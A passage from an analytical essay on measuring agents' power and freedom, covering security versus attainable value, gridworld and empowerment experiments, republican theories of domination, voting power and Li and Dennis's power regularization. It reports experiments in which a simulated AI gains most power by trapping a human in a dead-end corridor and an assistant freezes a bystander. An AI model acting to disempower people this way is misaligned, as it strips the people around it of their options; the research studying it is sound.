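| **T: repay** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **B: default** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the borrower can only repay, the lender prefers to be generous and the borrower gets 3. Once default is possible, the borrower does better by defaulting, whatever the lender does. The lender expects this and lends cautiously, so the borrower gets 2. This outcome is the only equilibrium of the full table.

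The borrower gains by every measure in the previous section, but its equilibrium payoff falls. Its security value rises from 1 to 2. Its best attainable value rises from 3 to 4, and so would its attainable value if the lender kept lending generously.

| Options | Borrower's security value | Borrower's best attainable value | Borrower's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repay only** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
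| **Repay or default** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Repay only, lender can't be generous** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing an opponent's option can hurt an agent in the same way. If the borrower can only repay and the lender can no longer be generous, the borrower's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The borrower's security value stays at 1, because the lender could already choose to be cautious.

The option to default harms the borrower because the lender knows about it. If the lender didn't know, the borrower would get 4. The harm also depends on the order of moves. If the borrower could publicly commit before the lender decided, it would commit to repaying and get 3, so the option to default would do no harm.

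A player can also gain by visibly giving up an option. Turner mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner acknowledges that multi-agent POWER leaves out this advantage, since it takes the other players' strategies as given and doesn't account for how committing first can influence them.

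The security value still limits how much a player can lose. In any equilibrium, a player gets at least its security value, because it could always switch to the strategy that guarantees it. Gaining an option can't lower a player's security value, so its equilibrium payoff can fall by at most the gap between its old payoff and that value. The borrower could have lost at most 2, and it lost 1.

### Gridworld experiments from 2022

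Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured the POWER of two simulated agents that share a maze. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. Harris and Suo draw each agent's goal independently at random. They train the human to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random, then freeze the human's policy and train the AI against it. An agent's POWER in a state is the value it achieves from there when both agents follow their trained policies, averaged over many pairs of goals and normalised.

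The AI's POWER is close to Stavrianos's definition, since the AI plays a best response to the human's policy. The human's POWER departs from that definition because the human never adapts to the trained AI. It measures how well a policy the human learned without the AI works once the AI is present, and a human who could respond might do better.

The maze has 31 open cells, which gives 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these pairs, first letting the agents occupy the same cell and then forbidding it. They did this for short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) and far-sighted ones (0.99).

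| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other even though their goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default. The rule against sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both had fewer options when they stood next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. While varying the discount factor, Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above 0.9.

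The negative correlations without the rule depend heavily on how Harris and Suo drew the goals. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so when the AI moves, the rewards of all the cells around the human change. If each agent cared only about its own position, then without the rule neither could affect the other, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. The blocked corridor is better evidence of competition, because there the AI physically takes away the human's options.

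In a summary of the project, Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. Harris and Suo, however, caution that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, and they ask for a systematic study of when the misalignment occurs.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and a later state, usually maximised over the ways the agent might choose its actions. Unlike POWER, it doesn't involve goals.

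In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

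| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push adjacent boxes** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push or pull adjacent boxes** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no need to go there. Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small, so a rate of 43% means the bystander lost nothing in most layouts. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence that helping one person can harm another.

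The last row also shows the difference between what the assistant can do and what it does. An assistant that can freeze the bystander at any time could do so permanently, so the bystander can guarantee itself almost nothing under either objective. The bystander's measured empowerment, however, depends on whether the assistant actually freezes it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes it to remove them. An assistant maximising empowerment already plans for a bystander that moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze it.

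Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the others, but the user earned less reward. In all these experiments the bystander plans its route by a fixed method and never adapts its strategy to the assistant.

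Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, bring responses into the measure itself. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state and interfere with everyone else's. An agent has a limited budget for its actions and distributes it so as to maximise its own empowerment, given how the others distribute theirs. Shah and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium of this game. If each agent controls a single quantity, its empowerment in bits is

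½ · log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)).

With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, an undisturbed agent has 1 bit. If another agent adds interference of 2, this falls to half a bit. The formula treats the other agent's actions as noise, so it describes unintentional interference but doesn't give the agent's guarantee against an enemy.

Shah and colleagues tested the measure on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with an agent applying torque at its hinge. When both agents sought their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright, stay there and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When the right-hand agent instead tried to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment, giving the right-hand agent more torque let the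 left-hand one get upright in more cases. Making one agent stronger can therefore raise or lower the other's empowerment, depending on whose empowerment the stronger agent seeks.

The agents in this experiment only partly respond to each other. The measure uses an equilibrium, but each agent chooses its next movement assuming that the others will do nothing.

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how extra options change outcomes when all the players respond and reach a new equilibrium. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain, trade or persuade on their behalf, and a regulator sets the rules to make the result as fair or as efficient as possible. Shapira and colleagues estimated the payoffs from about 80,000 simulated games among 13 models. They then worked out the equilibrium after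 one more model became available to both sides, for every possible starting set of at least two models.

In one example, Alice and Bob get payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50, and the regulator's fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator instead switches to rules under which nobody uses the new model and fairness is 0.990. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. The new model changed both payoffs without being used, because the regulator responded to what Alice would have done with it.

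Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 such releases for each type of game and each aim of the regulator. One side often gained while the other lost. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither side used the new model. This pattern was more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games where the regulator aimed for fairness, it rose from 25.0% to 40.6% of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost. A ban gives the regulator another way to respond, and a release can change which combination of rules and bans the regulator prefers.

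These equilibria were calculated rather than observed in a real market, and the newest of the 13 models dates from early 2025. Earlier game theorists had constructed examples in which extra options do harm. Shapira and colleagues found the same effect in payoffs from games not designed to produce it.

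## Does an opponent's unused ability to interfere reduce an agent's power?

In the model-release example, an option that nobody used changed the result because the regulator responded to it. Republican philosophers, who draw on the political thought of ancient Rome, argue that an unused option can matter even when nobody responds to it. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Philip Pettit, the best-known of them, describes their standard case of a slave whose gentle and gullible master lets him do almost anything he likes. The Romans still regarded such a slave as unfree because he had a master.

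Suppose the slave can spend the day in any of three places, and the master can either allow this or confine him.

| | Allow | Confine |
|---|---|---|
| **Market** | Market | Confined |
| **Theatre** | Theatre | Confined |
| **Friend's house** | Friend's house | Confined |

Let confinement score 0 under every goal, and let the three places have independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the master always allows the slave's choice, the slave attains 3/4 on average, as much as a free person with the same three options. But the slave's security value is 0 for every goal, while the free person's averages 3/4.

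### Dependence on another's will

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere more or less at will. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she can speak only if the employer allows it.

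Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, sets out an argument Pettit made for this view in 2001. If freedom meant being able to do what you want, you could become free by no longer wanting whatever others forbid. Isaiah Berlin used this point to argue that freedom must also cover options a person doesn't want. Pettit adds that you shouldn't be able to become free by flattering the people who could stop you. He concludes that a free person's preferences must be decisive whatever they are and whatever other people prefer.

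These requirements correspond to two choices that go into every measure of power: how to treat the agent's goals and what to assume about the opponent. The security value for a single goal meets only the requirement about other people. Suppose the master can't confine the slave but can send him to the market whatever the slave chooses. A slave who wants only to go to the market can guarantee it, so he has the highest possible security value. But if he came to prefer the theatre, the master could still send him to the market. To capture Pettit's idea, we have to ask, for each of the three places, whether the slave can ensure that he goes there. Under either master, he can't ensure that he goes to the theatre.

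### The reply from probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the liberal view that freedom is the absence of interference. They argue that this view can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without treating the mere possibility of interference as a loss of freedom. Their argument, summarised in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018), relies on combinations of actions and on probabilities.

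Suppose the slave can flatter or criticise his master on Monday, and stay at home or go to the theatre on Tuesday. If he criticises the master, the master will keep him at home on Tuesday. A free person can choose any of the four combinations, but the slave can't both criticise and go to the theatre. Even if he always flatters the master, so that the master never has to stop him, he still has only three combinations to choose from. If each combination's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best available score averages 4/5 for the free person and 3/4 for the slave. Having to keep a master happy therefore lowers the slave's average attainable value.

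Carter and Kramer also consider how likely interference would be if a person tried each action, and count the interference in proportion to that likelihood. Braham (2006), in *Measuring specific freedom*, proposes a formal measure of this kind for game forms, the probability that a person succeeds in an action given that they attempt it. If the master would stop any attempt with probability *p*, the slave's freedom to go to the theatre is 1 − *p*, and his average attainable value in the opening example is (1 − *p*) · 3/4.

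A small risk can matter a great deal if the slave has to live with it for years. Suppose that each year there is a probability *h* that a harsh master takes over and confines the slave for good. Until then, the slave goes to his favourite place. His POWER is

3/4 · (1 − γ)(1 − *h*) / (1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

If *h* is 5% and γ is 0.99, the slave's POWER is about 0.12, compared with 0.75 for a free person. A less patient slave (γ = 0.5) has a POWER of about 0.68. So having a kind master today doesn't give a patient slave a high attainable value if the kindness may not last.

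In the abstract of his 2008 chapter *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter calls his position the equivalent-judgements thesis. It holds that liberals and republicans define freedom differently but make very similar judgements about who is freer than whom. He adds that this could be because the two definitions refer to the same thing, or to different things that usually occur together.

The definitions give different results when interference is extremely unlikely whatever the slave does. Carter and Shnayderman say this would require a master who is very unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave or give him away, or to die without arranging for his release, yet who chooses not to free him now. They accept that such a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else, but find the scenario wildly unrealistic.

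The case of a slave whose master is certain to be kind is unrealistic, which limits its practical importance, but a measure of power should still give a sensible answer for it. Attainable value gives this slave and a free person the same score. That is right if we want to know what each can bring about as things stand, but wrong if we want to know what each can bring about without relying on anyone else's goodwill.

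Republicans also point to effects on third parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, last revised June 2026) describes a wife whose society permits husbands to frustrate their wives' choices. Even if her own husband is kind, employers may be less willing to offer her work because of his power. Attainable value already includes this loss, since the employers' behaviour is part of her actual circumstances.

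### Freedom as independence

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, take a position between the two camps. Like republicans, they require that constraints be absent robustly, across a range of possible circumstances. Unlike Pettit, they make no exception for interference such as punishment under laws that the citizens control. According to Moen, they argue that every constraint one person imposes on another needs a justification, even when a good one exists, and that a theory of freedom should identify all such constraints. A prisoner can demand a justification for her imprisonment, so they count her as unfree even if the law is fair.

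Carter and Shnayderman reply that this makes freedom impossible. In their example, Mark naps while his wife is at home with a kitchen knife. Because she could easily kill him, List and Valentini's view implies that he is as unfree as the slave of the kindly master. It also implies that he is as unfree as someone whose partner is about to stab them, since he has no freedom left to lose in an actual attack.

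The security value has the same limitation. It is 0 under both the kindly master and a cruel one, so it can't reflect the harm the cruel master does. The attainable value can, because it drops from 3/4 under the kindly master to 0 under one who always confines the slave.

Counting only interference that the law permits would rule out the stabbing, but Carter and Shnayderman respond that the law still permits many small kinds of interference. A neighbour may mow the lawn while Mark is trying to sleep, and his wife may get to the bathroom before him.

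They also discuss List and Valentini's own example of the US Patriot Act, which gave the government new powers over everyone in the country. Joe, a white Christian, works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa, a devout young Muslim from Pakistan, is studying nuclear physics. If possibility is all that matters, the act reduces their freedom equally, although the government is much more likely to use its powers against Musa. This is a strong reason to include probabilities, though it doesn't show that Joe loses nothing when the government has powers over him that it never uses.

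Moen argues more generally that protecting one person from interference means restricting what others can do, and those restrictions are themselves interference. An electric fence makes its owner safer by keeping everyone else out. In an option table, deleting a column for one person deletes a row for another. If every restriction counts against freedom, a society can't protect everyone's freedom robustly. Moen allows that Robinson Crusoe could have complete protection on an island that nobody else can reach.

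Some guarantees also exclude each other. If one passenger can ensure that she gets the last seat on a train, nobody else can. Pettit avoids such conflicts by limiting his concern to basic liberties. These are the choices people need for a good life in their society, specified by law so that everyone can exercise them at the same time.

None of these philosophers presents their view as a measure on option tables, but the closest matches are as follows.

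| View | Interference that counts | Closest formal measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Pettit** | Whatever an existing agent could do more or less at will | Whether the person can ensure each option against that agent |
| **Carter and Kramer** | Any interference, in proportion to its probability if the person tries the action | Probability of success for each action, or attainable value once we add goals |
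| **List and Valentini** | Whatever anyone could easily do, whether or not the law allows it | Whether the person can ensure each option against everyone |

Attainable value doesn't fully match Carter's view, because it depends on how much the agent values the results. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, counts people as unfree to do something only if others have made it impossible, so neither threats nor offers make them unfree. Suppose a parking space is worth $15 to a driver. A $10 fine lowers her attainable value to $5, and an offer of $10,000 for parking elsewhere raises it to $10,000. In Carter's view, she is free to park there in both cases. Pettit, by contrast, counts credible threats as interference.

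### The meteor and the "assume" operation

If possible interference from any source counts against an agent's power, the agent may have none. The umbrella example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* shows how easily this can happen. An agent controls a set of outcomes if one of its options guarantees an outcome in the set and another guarantees an outcome outside it. If the environment's only possibilities are rain and sun, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella.

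Adding the meteor column removes this control, because in that column the agent is never born and every option leads to the same outcome. To control a set of outcomes, the agent would need one row with all its outcomes inside the set and another with all its outcomes outside it. The meteor outcome is in every row, so it would have to be both inside and outside the set. The agent therefore controls no set, however many options it has.

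If an agent can guarantee *v* without the meteor and the meteor outcome scores *m*, the possibility of a meteor strike makes its security value the lower of *v* and *m*. If no outcome is worse than the meteor, a king and a prisoner have the same security value. Attainable value hardly changes, because the meteor is so unlikely.

Garrabrant's solution is an operation called "assume", which deletes columns from the table. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent again controls whether it has an umbrella. A matching operation called "commit" deletes rows. Each side's columns are the other side's rows, so an opponent that commits to avoiding an option makes the same change to the table as an analyst who assumes the opponent won't use it.

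The operation doesn't determine which columns to delete. Like the meteor column, the kindly master's "confine" column leads to the same outcome in every row. Deleting it would give the slave control over where he spends the day. Any reason for deleting the meteor column but keeping the master's has to come from outside the table. The same question arises when choosing which probabilities to allow the adversary in a robust decision process.

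### Which columns can we leave out?

#### Improbable columns

If we deleted every column with a probability below some threshold, such as 1%, the result would depend on how we list the columns. We would keep a single column for a 3% chance that a stranger stops the agent. But if we listed four possible strangers separately, each with a probability of 0.75%, we would delete all four columns, even though the danger is the same.

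We can avoid this by limiting the total probability of the columns we delete. If that total is 1%, a guarantee based on the other columns holds with at least 99% probability. We still have to decide which columns make up the 1%, and check that the probabilities don't change with the agent's choice, because a master who never confines an obedient slave may confine a disobedient one.

Weighting all the columns by their probabilities requires no threshold and gives attainable value, as Carter and Kramer would recommend. By this measure, even a small chance of interference can outweigh an extra option, as the break-even probabilities for six and seven options showed, but an ability to interfere that nobody would ever use does not reduce the agent's power.

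Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have tried to identify which possibilities of interference we can ignore, using a test that doesn't rely directly on probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask what would change if everyone learned that a person wasn't the type to interfere. In a patriarchal society, if everyone learned that a particular husband was benevolent, employers might offer his wife work. His possible hostility therefore matters even though he isn't hostile. Where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the news would change nothing, so his possible hostility can be ignored.

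Critics object that this brings probability back in, since people would ignore the news only if they already thought interference unlikely. They also describe a husband who could stop his terminally ill wife from leaving the house. She is deeply depressed and doesn't want to leave, and everyone knows this. Learning that he would never stop her would change nobody's behaviour, but he still has the power to stop her. The example is a problem for Ingham and Lovett because republicans want freedom to include options a person doesn't currently want.

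#### Columns that nobody chooses

Another possibility is to delete columns that depend on nature and keep those that depend on people. Most philosophers who define freedom as the absence of obstacles make a similar distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person behind a door that someone else has locked is unfree to leave, while a person behind a snowdrift is merely unable to. This standard would delete the meteor column but keep the master's column.

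Whether this distinction is right depends on what we want to measure. A person trapped by snow can't bring about anything outdoors, so a measure of power should include the snow even if a measure of freedom doesn't. But we still have a reason to treat people more cautiously than weather. People, unlike weather, can learn the agent's goals and respond to its plans, so their past behaviour may be a poor guide once the agent does something new.

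This approach doesn't resolve the kitchen knife example, and it raises a further problem about groups. As Pettit reports, Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that if possible interference is enough for domination, no one can escape it, because for any person there is some group of others that could overpower them by joining forces.

Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent who could interfere with you from one who might come into being and could then interfere. Both possibilities give you reason to worry in proportion to the probability of interference. But only an existing agent has actual power over you, and Pettit considers that power objectionable however unlikely the agent is to use it.

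He adds that agents must know about a power to have it. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer only if each knows the others would back an attempt to drive the newcomer out. If they don't know this, they might come to dominate the newcomer but don't yet. Turner and colleagues' lottery example raises the same issue for an agent's own options.

Pettit's distinction fits a table for a single moment better than a table for the whole future. In a game with many steps, a column can describe others' possible actions over the whole game, including forming an alliance next year and using it the year after. The security value then takes into account an alliance that doesn't exist yet. Pettit would exclude that column from the guarantee and weigh it by its probability, but he would include everything an existing agent could do now.

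According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics find the requirement of shared knowledge ad hoc and think that too many groups would still meet it. Kolodny also argues that the members of a group are likely to discover what they could do together. Pettit accepts this but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to arise later. His distinction explains why the master differs from a conspiracy that nobody has thought of, but not why the master differs from Mark's wife, who exists and knows where the knife is.

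#### Columns ruled out by a commitment

Republicans usually answer the knife example by pointing out that the law would punish Mark's wife for interfering, but not a slave's master. They therefore count only interference that someone could carry out with impunity.

Punishment discourages interference without making it impossible. Suppose an opponent who interferes has a 70% chance of receiving a penalty of 10. The opponent expects to gain by interfering only if it values the interference at more than 7. A higher penalty protects the agent against more hostile opponents, but there could always be an even more hostile one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses what level of enforcement would be enough, and notes that even if every stabbing led to prosecution, some people would still get stabbed.

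Moen notes that enforcement also depends on officials being willing to apply the law and citizens reporting crimes. If the slave can't rely on his master's goodwill, we can ask why Mark may rely on the goodwill of the police. A republican can answer that many people would have to turn against Mark at once, while the slave depends on a single person. This difference in degree gives Mark a guarantee against some changes in other people's attitudes, but not all.

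Pettit accepts a limited guarantee. He thinks people need enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that social norms can provide some of it. This is a reasonable aim for a society, but it doesn't tell us exactly which columns to delete. Moen also finds this requirement too vague to determine exactly how much protection republican freedom demands.

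Commitments are easier to use in a formal model, where we can specify exactly which options they remove. In Heitzig and Potham's earlier measure, for example, people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't committed to avoiding.

### Voting

Voters can hold power over one another without hostility. Suppose three people decide between yes and no by majority. None can guarantee either result, because the other two might both vote the other way. If each voter scores 1 for their preferred result and 0 for the other, each voter's security value is 0.

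Yet each voter often matters. The other two can vote in four ways, and in the two where they disagree, the third decides the result. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the share of the others' possible voting patterns in which a voter's own vote changes the result. Here it is 1/2.

The measure has a simple connection to attainable value. Suppose the others toss coins, and let β be the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The voter decides with probability β and then gets the preferred result. Otherwise the result is already settled, and the voter likes it half the time. The average attainable value is therefore

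β + (1 − β)/2 = (1 + β)/2.

The table compares several rules for a voter who is equally likely to want yes or no. Under unanimity, yes wins only if all three vote for it. Under dictatorship, only one other person's choice counts.

| Rule | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Average attainable value | Goal-averaged security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority of three** | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Majority of five** | 3/8 | 11/16 | 0 |
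| **Unanimity of three** | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| **Somebody else is dictator** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Majority rule gives a voter a higher attainable value than unanimity but a lower security value. Under unanimity, a voter can guarantee a no but not a yes. The security value is also the same for a member of a majority committee and a dictator's subject, since neither can guarantee anything.

The subject still gets the preferred result half the time, by luck. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the increase in that probability if you try. If a member of the three-person committee abstains and a coin breaks ties, the member's luck is 1/2. Voting raises the probability to 3/4, so the member's decisiveness is 1/4. This is half the Penrose–Banzhaf measure because Barry compares voting with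 abstaining rather than with voting the other way.

Barry defines power as an ability to overcome resistance, whether or not anyone actually resists. By that definition, the slave has no power to go to the theatre against his master's will, even though the master never resists. But the slave's choice does determine where he spends the day, so it would be misleading to attribute everything he gets to luck.

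The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is useful for comparing voting rules before anyone knows how people will vote. It can be a poor guide to an actual committee because it gives every pattern of votes the same weight. If two of the three members always vote together, the third never decides anything, but the third's measure is still 1/2. The third member's attainable value, based on how the others actually vote, falls to 1/2 if the pair's choices are independent of what the third wants, and to 0 if the pair always wants the opposite.

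A voter in a permanent minority therefore has good reason to care about the security value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such a minority can take part in every democratic decision and still suffer oppression. A right to veto certain decisions would protect the minority even if the majority never changed its mind, but it would also let the minority block decisions that most people want.

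The committee also shows why it matters whether other people act as a group. Any two members can fix the result by voting together, so each member faces a pair that could overrule them. Each member's security value is therefore 0, even if the pair have never spoken. On Pettit's account, the pair has power as a group only once its members know that they can act together. Braham considers the coalitions a person belongs to, arguing that in an important way, negative freedom is "membership of powerful coalitions".

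### A measure of ability and a rule of choice

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected to it as a general rule for making decisions, criticizing John Rawls, who had used it to argue for principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash.

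Suppose the New York job scores 40, the Chicago job scores 100, a fatal crash scores 0, and there are no other dangers. Under maximin, the person should take the New York job however small the risk of a crash. By expected score, the person should fly to Chicago unless the probability of a crash is above 60%. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to base a decision entirely on an extremely unlikely outcome.

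This is a convincing objection to maximin as a rule of choice, but a measure of ability need not be one. The security value is the 40 that the person could guarantee, even if they sensibly decide to fly instead.

The reply is weaker when somebody uses the measure to choose between positions or laws. A legislator who tries to raise everyone's security value as far as possible is following maximin on their behalf, and might ban kitchen knives to prevent a very unlikely attack. Carter and Shnayderman point out that a society without knives would probably leave most people less free overall, because they need knives for so many other things. Pettit's standard doesn't require such a ban, since the standard is adequate protection of basic liberties rather than the highest possible guarantee.

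## Can one measure combine guaranteed and attainable value?

The simplest way to combine the two values is a weighted average. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed such a rule for people who must choose without knowing any probabilities. The chooser multiplies each option's worst possible score by *w* and its best by 1 − *w*, adds the two, and picks the option with the highest total. Setting *w* to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 counts only the best case.

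In the opening table, the safe row scores 5 whatever the weight, and the risky row scores

*w* · 1 + (1 − *w*) · 10 = 10 − 9*w*.

The risky row therefore scores higher if *w* is below 5/9. With equal weights it scores 5.5, which is also the agent's score if we rate the agent by its best row. We could instead average the agent's security value and its best attainable value, which gives (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. But no single row offers both a guaranteed 5 and a possible 10, because the 5 comes from the safe row and the 10 from the risky one.

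### What the weight means

The weight can be a probability. Suppose the agent picks a row, and somebody else sees it and picks the column. If that person is hostile with probability *w* and helpful otherwise, the row's expected score equals its Hurwicz score. Usually, though, nobody knows how likely the agent is to meet an enemy, so the weight expresses how cautious the person using the measure wants to be. Two people who agree on every entry in the table can rank two agents differently because they chose different weights.

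Hurwicz's rule also depends only on a row's best and worst scores, so a row with one 10 and ninety-nine 1s gets the same score as a row with one 1 and ninety-nine 10s. If we know the probabilities of the columns, we can replace the best score with the expected score. When left and right are equally likely, the risky row then scores 5.5 − 4.5*w*, which is lower than the safe row's score once *w* exceeds 1/9.

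The same mixture ranks the undisturbed agent with six options above the agent with seven when *w* is greater than 9/196, so the ranking depends on the choice of weight. This threshold is also the break-even probability of facing a hostile opponent who knows the agent's goal.

### One agent's power over another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a mixture of this kind to make teams of artificial agents less fragile. An assembly line, for example, produces more than separate workers do, but it stops if any one of them stops. Li and Dennis measure agent *j*'s power over agent *i* by how far *j* could cut *i*'s expected return by acting against it for a single step and then going back to its usual behaviour:

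power of *j* over *i* = (*i*'s expected return) − (*i*'s expected return if *j* now takes the action that is worst for *i*).

Each agent then maximises its expected return minus λ times the power that others have over it. The designer chooses λ.

Their attack-defence game shows how the penalty works. Two players each choose a productive move, a guarded move or an attack. The table gives the row player's score, and the game is symmetric.

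| | Productive | Guarded | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Productive** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Guarded** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other player makes the productive move, answering with the same move earns 3, but the other player could have cut this to 0 by attacking. The other player's power over the productive player is therefore 3, and the penalised score is 3 − 3λ. The guarded move earns 2 and an attack can't reduce it, so its penalised score is also 2. The guarded move therefore scores higher when λ exceeds 1/3.

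In a single-step game like this one, subtracting the penalty gives the same result as mixing the expected and the worst score:

expected − λ · (expected − worst) = (1 − λ) · expected + λ · worst.

At λ = 1, only the worst score counts, and the best penalised score is the security value.

A larger version of the game has five moves, each giving up more reward for more protection than the one before. The last column follows from comparing the penalised scores.

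| Move | Score if the other player doesn't attack | Score under attack | Penalised score | Best for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | −2 | 3 − 5λ | Below 0.2 |
| **B** | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| **C** | 2 | 0.75 | 2 − 1.25λ | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| **D** | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 0.67 to 1 |
| **E** | 1 | 1 | 1 | Above 1 |

The power figure on its own can mislead, because it compares the worst that *j* could do with what *j* actually does. Li and Dennis point out that if every action open to *j* lowers *i*'s return by the same 10 points, *j* has no power over *i*. An opponent who is already doing its worst has no power by this definition either. A low figure can therefore mean that *i* is safe or that *j* is already doing about as much harm as it can. The penalised return avoids this problem because it also includes *i*'s return.

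Limiting the attack to one step also lets Li and Dennis's measure distinguish interference that the agent can recover from and interference that it can't. Suppose an agent earns 1 on each of ten steps. A colleague who can block it for only one step at a time has a power of 1 over it at the start, while a colleague who can block it permanently has a power of 10. Either colleague could keep the agent at 0 throughout, so its security value is 0 in both cases. But the measure misses harm that takes two hostile steps in a row, and Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work.

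### The penalty as a chance of sabotage

Li and Dennis prove that the penalised game always has an equilibrium. Nash's standard theorem doesn't apply directly, because the penalty depends on the players' strategies and not just on the actions they take. So they construct a second game with an adversary. With probability *p*, the adversary takes over one of the agent's colleagues for one randomly chosen step and does the agent as much harm as it can.

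In the attack-defence game, the productive move then earns 3 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, for an average of 3 − 3*p*. This is the penalised score with *p* in place of λ. The second game has ordinary payoffs, so Nash's theorem applies, and its equilibria carry over to the penalised game.

If the adversary strikes at one of *T* steps, the power at each step has a weight of only *p*/*T*. Li and Dennis's theorem sets *p* equal to λ, which is correct for one step or if the agents average power over the steps. If they add it up, as the paper's formula does, *p* has to be λ*T*.

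The equivalence gives the designer a way to choose λ. In the single-step game, a designer who thinks a colleague will turn hostile one time in three can set λ to 1/3. The equivalence also shows that the penalised return is a kind of attainable value, the best an agent can expect when the probability of sabotage is known.

The agents must keep applying the penalty after something has gone wrong. Suppose they applied it only at the start and chose to work separately rather than form an assembly line. Once one agent had failed, further sabotage would be impossible in the model, so the failure would lead the others to consider the assembly line safe. Li and Dennis avoid this by penalising power in every state, including states that the agents would never normally reach.

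### Results in a cooking game

Li and Dennis trained agents in two ways. The first method adds sabotage to the training: at each step, with probability λ, a colleague takes a harmful action instead of its usual one. The second method calculates at every step how much damage a harmful action would have done and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. This requires a simulator that can go back and try a different action, but the agents learn from every step instead of waiting for a rare act of sabotage.

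The main test was a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a reward for each soup. One can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a distant pot of its own, and they share a closer one. Cooks can't take ingredients out of a pot, so either can spoil a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. If one cook uses the shared pot and the other its own, they can make nine soups in the time allowed. If both use their own pots, they make eight, but neither can spoil the other's soup.

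In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that carries a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive one. The figures below are mostly averages over five runs. The power figures are totals over all steps, so they can exceed the reward.

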